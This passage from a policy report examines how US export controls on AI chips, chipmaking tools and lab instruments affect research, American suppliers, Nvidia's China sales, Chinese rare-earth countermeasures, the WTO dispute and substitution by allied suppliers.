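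Defenders of the controls are right that the exclusions exempt most American university research. This doesn't fully answer the complaint that controls chill research, because rules can deter people they don't apply to. The surveys and publication studies do show a chill, but they link it more convincingly to investigations than to licensing.

### AI laboratories

The EAR places few restrictions on American computer scientists who publish their papers, code and model weights. A Chinese student can train a model on her American university's H100s, since using the chips doesn't teach her how to make them. Companies that keep their weights secret can't use the fundamental research exclusion, so a new control on weights would probably affect them far more than universities.

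The controls directly harm Chinese university laboratories by preventing them from freely buying advanced chips, though some have bought them anyway. Reuters found in public tender records that Tsinghua University had acquired about 80 A100s after the 2022 controls took effect, and that the Harbin Institute of Technology had bought six in May 2023. Both purchases were small compared with the 2,048 chips that DeepSeek used to train V3.

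Academics are short of chips in most countries. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal et al., 2024) surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions and found that only about a tenth had access to H100s. A laboratory at Tsinghua is therefore better compared with another university than with an American AI company, and part of any gap between Chinese universities and the leading companies has causes other than export controls. The November 2026 rule may make chips harder to obtain in more countries, since suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a university in Brazil or Singapore.

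Export controls could affect research more by reducing collaboration than by limiting access to chips. AlShebli and colleagues (2024) analysed about five million AI papers and found that joint American and Chinese papers had more impact than similar papers that either country produced without the other. This may be because strong scientists are more likely to find partners abroad, though the study tried to allow for this by matching papers. Héau thinks AI researchers are not very aware of other security risks and probably know even less about export controls. If so, many are more likely to break a rule by accident than to abandon a project because of one.

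### Biology laboratories

Biologists deal with export controls more often because they exchange physical samples. An American laboratory needs a licence to send a listed virus even to a close ally, whatever it intends to publish. Some life science organisations have issued their own guidance on dual-use research, and Héau cites this as a contrast with AI.

Export controls make it harder for Chinese laboratories to get instruments. An ordinary university group that wants one of the American cytometers controlled under 3A069 can expect a refusal, even if it studies leukaemia and publishes everything. It may be able to buy a less capable model, or a similar one from another country if American rules don't cover it. The harm to research then depends on how much each experiment needs the controlled model's extra detectors.

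Export controls are one of several restrictions on research into dangerous pathogens. Funders attach conditions to their money, and safety rules determine which laboratories may do the work. These restrictions apply before an experiment starts, so they probably prevent more research than an export licence requirement at the end.

The United States and the Netherlands both require a licence to export the H5N1 virus, but only the Netherlands has required one for a paper explaining how to make it more transmissible. A laboratory that can build or modify viruses from published instructions may not need a sample of the virus.

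## Effects on trade and alliances

When the US government blocks a sale to China, the American seller loses the order, but the Chinese buyer may be able to get a substitute elsewhere, often from a company in an allied country. Controls therefore cost American companies revenue and cause friction with allies. China can also respond with its own export controls, as it has with rare earths and other minerals.

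### The cost to American suppliers

In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a 2024 paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Crosignani, Han and colleagues estimated what American companies lose when BIS restricts one of their Chinese customers. Their event study measured how the American suppliers' share prices moved around the dates when BIS added Chinese organisations to the Entity List or two similar lists. They used a commercial database to identify the suppliers, which gave them 250 events from 2010 to 2022, involving 156 suppliers.

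From ten days before each announcement to 20 days after it, the supplier's shares did about 2.5% worse than predicted from the rest of the market's movements, with most of the fall in the first few days. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and all of them together lost about $130 billion.

The $130 billion is a one-off fall in market value, not a yearly loss of sales. It reflects investors' expectations of future profits, which may be wrong. An average loss of $857 million, or 2.5%, implies that the average company was worth about $34 billion, so a few very large companies probably account for much of the total.

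Company accounts provide stronger evidence. Over the following three years, the suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6% and their employment by 6.6%, compared with similar American exporters to China. Their capital spending didn't fall significantly. These estimates may be a little high because they exclude 17 cases in which the first listing hurt the supplier's shares less than a later one did. Including those cases gave similar but less precise results.

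The suppliers also dropped Chinese customers that BIS had not listed, perhaps because they feared resale to a listed company or further controls. They ended 50% to 75% more of these relationships than the comparison group and formed at least 60% fewer new ones in China. They did not make up for this with new customers in the United States, Europe or allied countries in Asia.

The listed Chinese companies adapted more easily. They found new Chinese suppliers, so their total number of suppliers hardly changed, and the revenue of their existing suppliers outside the United States rose. The study counts suppliers, however, so it can't show whether the replacement products were as good.

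*CTRL+EXP+DEL* (Basker and Kamal, 2026) suggests that export controls also harm parts of a company's business that they don't cover. It uses US Census Bureau data to examine the controls the United States imposed on exports to Russia in 2014. Affected companies also exported less of their other products and sold less to other countries, and their average payroll fell. The share of American exports subject to controls doubled between 2010 and 2024, so these losses may now affect more trade.

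Larger figures in this debate often come from models of policies that nobody has adopted. *Decoupling Risks* (2025), from the American technology think tank ITIF, predicts almost 500,000 fewer jobs in industries that depend on chipmakers if American chip companies lose the Chinese market completely. The actual controls cover only a limited set of products.

### Charging for a licence

Nvidia's losses are easier to see because the company reports them. After the US government restricted exports of its H20 chip in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold chips and purchase commitments. It also said it could not ship another $2.5 billion of H20 chips that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion in sales the next quarter.

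In August 2025, Nvidia and its American competitor AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold to China, including the H20, in return for licences. The agreement raised two legal objections. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and in 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exporters because it was based on the value of the cargo, not the cost of the service. The Export Control Reform Act bars the government from charging a fee for handling a licence application.

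The companies couldn't sell without the government's permission, so officials could make only a weak argument that the payment was not a tax because the companies agreed to pay it. But a court may never decide whether it was a tax, since the companies with the clearest right to sue wanted the licences.

The arrangement also conflicts with the purpose of export controls. A payment to the Treasury doesn't reduce any security risk from selling a chip to China, and if the sale is harmless, there was no security reason to block it. A share of the revenue gives the government a financial reason to approve sales.

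The US government collected its money from H200 sales to China through a 25% import tariff on chips that pass through the United States on the way, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). The Constitution allows import tariffs, so this is legally safer than a revenue share. A critic could still argue that a tariff on goods imported only to be re-exported is really a tax on exports.

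The Chinese government bargained over the same chips by discouraging companies from buying them. In July 2025, weeks after the United States agreed to license the H20 again, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the chip. Chinese officials later restricted imports of the H200 as well and encouraged companies to use Chinese processors, so an American licence did not guarantee a sale.

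### How many H200s went to China

In the latest official account of deliveries, Under Secretary Kessler told a House committee on 14 July 2026 that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

By 11 May, BIS had approved 879,868 chips for Chinese companies, out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to figures that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released on 19 November. Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) notes that the total includes AMD's MI325X as well as the H200, and that approvals are not completed sales. In May, about ten companies had permission to buy H200s but none had received any, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026).

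More than 30% of the approved chips were for companies that the Pentagon has linked to the Chinese military, which Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, called "astonishing". Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* (2026) reports that Tencent, which was allowed 150,000 chips, had been on the Pentagon's list since January 2025, but Alibaba, Baidu and BYD were not on it when BIS approved their licences. BIS also refused most of Alibaba's request, allowing 75,000 of about 950,000 chips.

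Deliveries to China grew after July. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in the quarter that ended on 25 October, about 2.2% of its data-centre revenue, up from less than 1% in the previous quarter. That figure covers the whole Hopper generation, which includes the H200, and Nvidia did not publish the number of chips. At an assumed price of $25,000 to $30,000 each, the sales would amount to 80,000 to 96,000 chips.

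Nvidia's licensed sales to China over the two quarters came to less than $3.4 billion. That is hard to reconcile with a Reuters report, cited by Financial Express, that around 600,000 of its H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, since it would amount to less than $6,000 per chip. Either the 600,000 figure is too high or Nvidia had not recorded most of those chips as licensed sales to China. The same report said that several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s.

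On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped these shipments, including those BIS had approved. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reported that the company gave no reason. Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter assumes no revenue from data-centre processors in China.

### China's countermeasures

China's Export Control Law, which took effect in December 2020, gives the government a licensing system much like the American one. Article 48 allows the government to retaliate against a country that "abuses" export controls to harm China.

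In December 2024, a day after the United States tightened its controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Manufacturers use these metals in semiconductors and military equipment. In April 2025, after President Trump announced new tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earth elements. Two of them, dysprosium and terbium, go into heat-resistant magnets for electric cars and missiles.

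In October 2025 China announced controls on five more rare earths and on some foreign-made goods. A product made outside China could need a Chinese licence if controlled Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of its value. China was clearly imitating the American de minimis and foreign direct product rules, though with a far lower threshold.

China suspended the October controls for a year after Trump and Xi met in South Korea. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension by two months, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports a similar extension for the metals. The suspension never covered the licences for the first seven rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

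| Chinese measure | Introduced | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States | December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Ban on dual-use exports to American military users | December 2024 | In force |
| Licences for seven rare earths | April 2025 | In force |
| Licences for five more rare earths and some foreign-made products | October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

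China's controls also affect European companies. Its licence requirement for the first seven rare earths it controlled applies to exports to every country. In July 2026 China also put 14 EU entities on its export control list, which bars Chinese companies from selling them dual-use items. It did so eight months after its truce with the United States, and the listing is not among the measures it suspended under that truce.

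The rare earth controls gave China bargaining power because it refines more than 90% of the world's supply. The United States suspended its Affiliates Rule in exchange for China pausing the controls. But the more often China withholds rare earths, the more reason other countries have to pay for their own mines and refineries. Jensen Huang describes the same risk for American chips.

### The dispute at the World Trade Organization

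In December 2022, China filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization (WTO) about the American chip controls. WTO rules generally forbid members from restricting exports except through taxes or duties, and require them to treat other members alike. A licence requirement that applies to China but not to Germany appears to break both rules.

The United States relies on the security exception in Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. The exception allows a member to take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" if the action relates to nuclear materials, relates to arms or other goods supplied directly or indirectly to a military establishment, or is taken in time of war or "other emergency in international relations".

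The American government maintains that each country decides for itself whether the security exception applies, but WTO dispute panels disagree. In 2019 a panel in a case between Ukraine and Russia decided that it could check whether an emergency existed, although it left Russia much freedom to choose its response. In December 2022 other panels rejected the American security defence for tariffs on steel and aluminium and for a rule on labelling goods from Hong Kong. The Hong Kong panel accepted that relations were tense but found no emergency.

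On that reasoning, China would have a fair case against controls on chips for a shopping website, and a weaker one if the chips were for an army laboratory. The United States would answer, as Sullivan argued, that civilian and military uses can't be separated in China. A panel would then have to decide whether goods that might reach an army count as supplies for it.

A WTO panel seems unlikely to rule on this soon, because the dispute doesn't appear to have gone beyond consultations. Even a Chinese victory might achieve little, since a losing government can stop a ruling from becoming binding by appealing it. The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019, because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. China may also not want a narrow reading of the exception, since it would probably need the same defence for its rare earth controls.

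### When another supplier fills the order

Suppose a Chinese chip factory orders 100 etching machines a year from an American company, and the United States bans the sale. The American company loses 100 sales whether or not Japan joins the ban. If Japan doesn't join and a Japanese company can supply 70 similar machines, the factory is only 30 machines short. If Japan also bans the sale and nobody else makes the machine, the factory is short of all 100.

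The factory's loss is therefore:

Loss to the target = original order × (1 − share that others replace)

The shortage caused by an export ban depends on the quality of substitutes as well as their number. If a factory loses access to 100 American machines and buys 70 Japanese ones that each do only 80% as much work, those replace 56 American machines and the factory is short of 44. The shortage can also shrink over time. If Japan joins the ban but a Chinese company learns to make 20 equivalent machines in the first year and 40 in the second, the shortage falls from 80 to 60.

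The example also shows why allies hesitate. Japan would have to give up 70 sales a year and risk Chinese retaliation to make an American policy work. The United States has a harder time asking Japan to do this when the US government itself approves chip sales to China and takes a share of the proceeds.

The United States restricted exports of advanced chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. Japan followed in July 2023 and the Netherlands that September, so for most of a year Chinese companies could still order Japanese and Dutch machines of kinds that American companies could no longer sell them. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a working paper from the European Commission's research centre, uses monthly trade data from 2017 to August 2024 to compare sales to China of products covered by the American controls with sales of other products to China and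 sales of the same products elsewhere.

American chip exports to China fell by at least a fifth. Exports of chipmaking equipment to China from the EU and five Asian economies rose by 66% on average, or about $11 billion a year. The increase was 139% for the EU and 65% for Japan. Taiwan's equipment exports fell by 38%, which the researchers attribute to its close ties with the American chip industry.

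These numbers do not quite prove that allies took over American orders. The study found no significant fall in American equipment exports, so many of the extra European and Japanese machines were probably not replacing American ones. China was also subsidising new factories for older kinds of chip, and those factories need plenty of equipment. Allowing for changes in demand for closely related products reduced the increase from 66% to about 37%.

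Stockpiling explains some of the rest. Exports rose most after the American measures of November 2023, when Japan and the Netherlands had already adopted controls. Bonnet and colleagues suggest that Chinese companies were buying the machines that were still available before governments restricted those too. In the example, a factory that expects Japan to join the ban might order three years' supply in advance. Long public negotiations with allies therefore weaken a control by giving companies time to stockpile before it takes effect.

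Trade totals also combine machines that are easy to replace with machines that are not. ASML is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, so once the Dutch government refused an export licence, 100% of the blocked demand went unfilled. For common etching or cleaning tools, the unfilled share may be close to zero unless several governments restrict them together.

### Countries that need licences for the first time

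The November 2026 rule extended the licence requirement for Nvidia's chips to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore. About 40 countries already needed licences for these chips, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The five added countries don't make a substitute for the chips, but chips diverted from them would supply China with the product that the United States is withholding.

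Because of the exemption for American-owned companies, a Malaysian data-centre operator needs a licence for chips that an American competitor in the same country can usually get without one. Thailand is an American treaty ally, and Singapore co-operates closely with the US armed forces, so their governments may well feel the rule punishes them for other people's smuggling.

The Commerce Department has also threatened governments that tolerate evasion. The Vanguard USA reported that the department could respond with import restrictions and additions to the Entity List. Such threats may improve enforcement, since Malaysia announced its data-centre disclosure plan while the United States was preparing the rule. They also give local companies a reason to consider Chinese chips, which come without American conditions.

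### The loss of American market share

Critics argue that controls speed up American companies' loss of market share by forcing Chinese companies to develop and buy alternatives. Supporters reply that China had already decided to move to alternatives. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* points out that reducing dependence on foreign chip and equipment suppliers was official policy before April 2018, when the United States cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company. The Made in China 2025 plan, for example, dates from 2015.

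China's government wants to build up its domestic chip industry, but a government plan doesn't by itself give a chipmaker customers. Chinese internet companies mostly preferred Nvidia's chips while they could get them. Crosignani and colleagues found that after the controls, Chinese companies listed by BIS turned to Chinese suppliers more than similar companies that BIS had not listed. Since China's industrial policy applied to both groups, the controls probably caused at least part of the change. They also cite a 2024 study by Han, Jiang and Mei, which found that American controls encouraged Chinese companies to innovate.

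The H200 sales are evidence for supporters of the controls. When the United States allowed sales of the chip to China, Chinese officials limited imports to protect domestic producers, and licensed sales never exceeded about 2% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. American companies may be unable to regain the Chinese market they lost in 2022, even if controls are lifted. Critics can answer that the controls themselves led China to avoid relying on American chips, and sales figures can't show whether the controls or China's push for self-reliance came first.

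Nvidia's results give little support to the related fear that lost sales will leave American companies unable to pay for research. Its data-centre revenue more than doubled in a year to $107.6 billion in the October quarter, and it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders, nearly 12 times its licensed sales to China, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026). CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* describes a study that found no effect of recent chip controls on innovation. Nvidia is a poor guide to other exporters, though, because buyers outside China have wanted almost every chip it could make. Companies that sell chipmaking tools or laboratory instruments may not have as much demand elsewhere.
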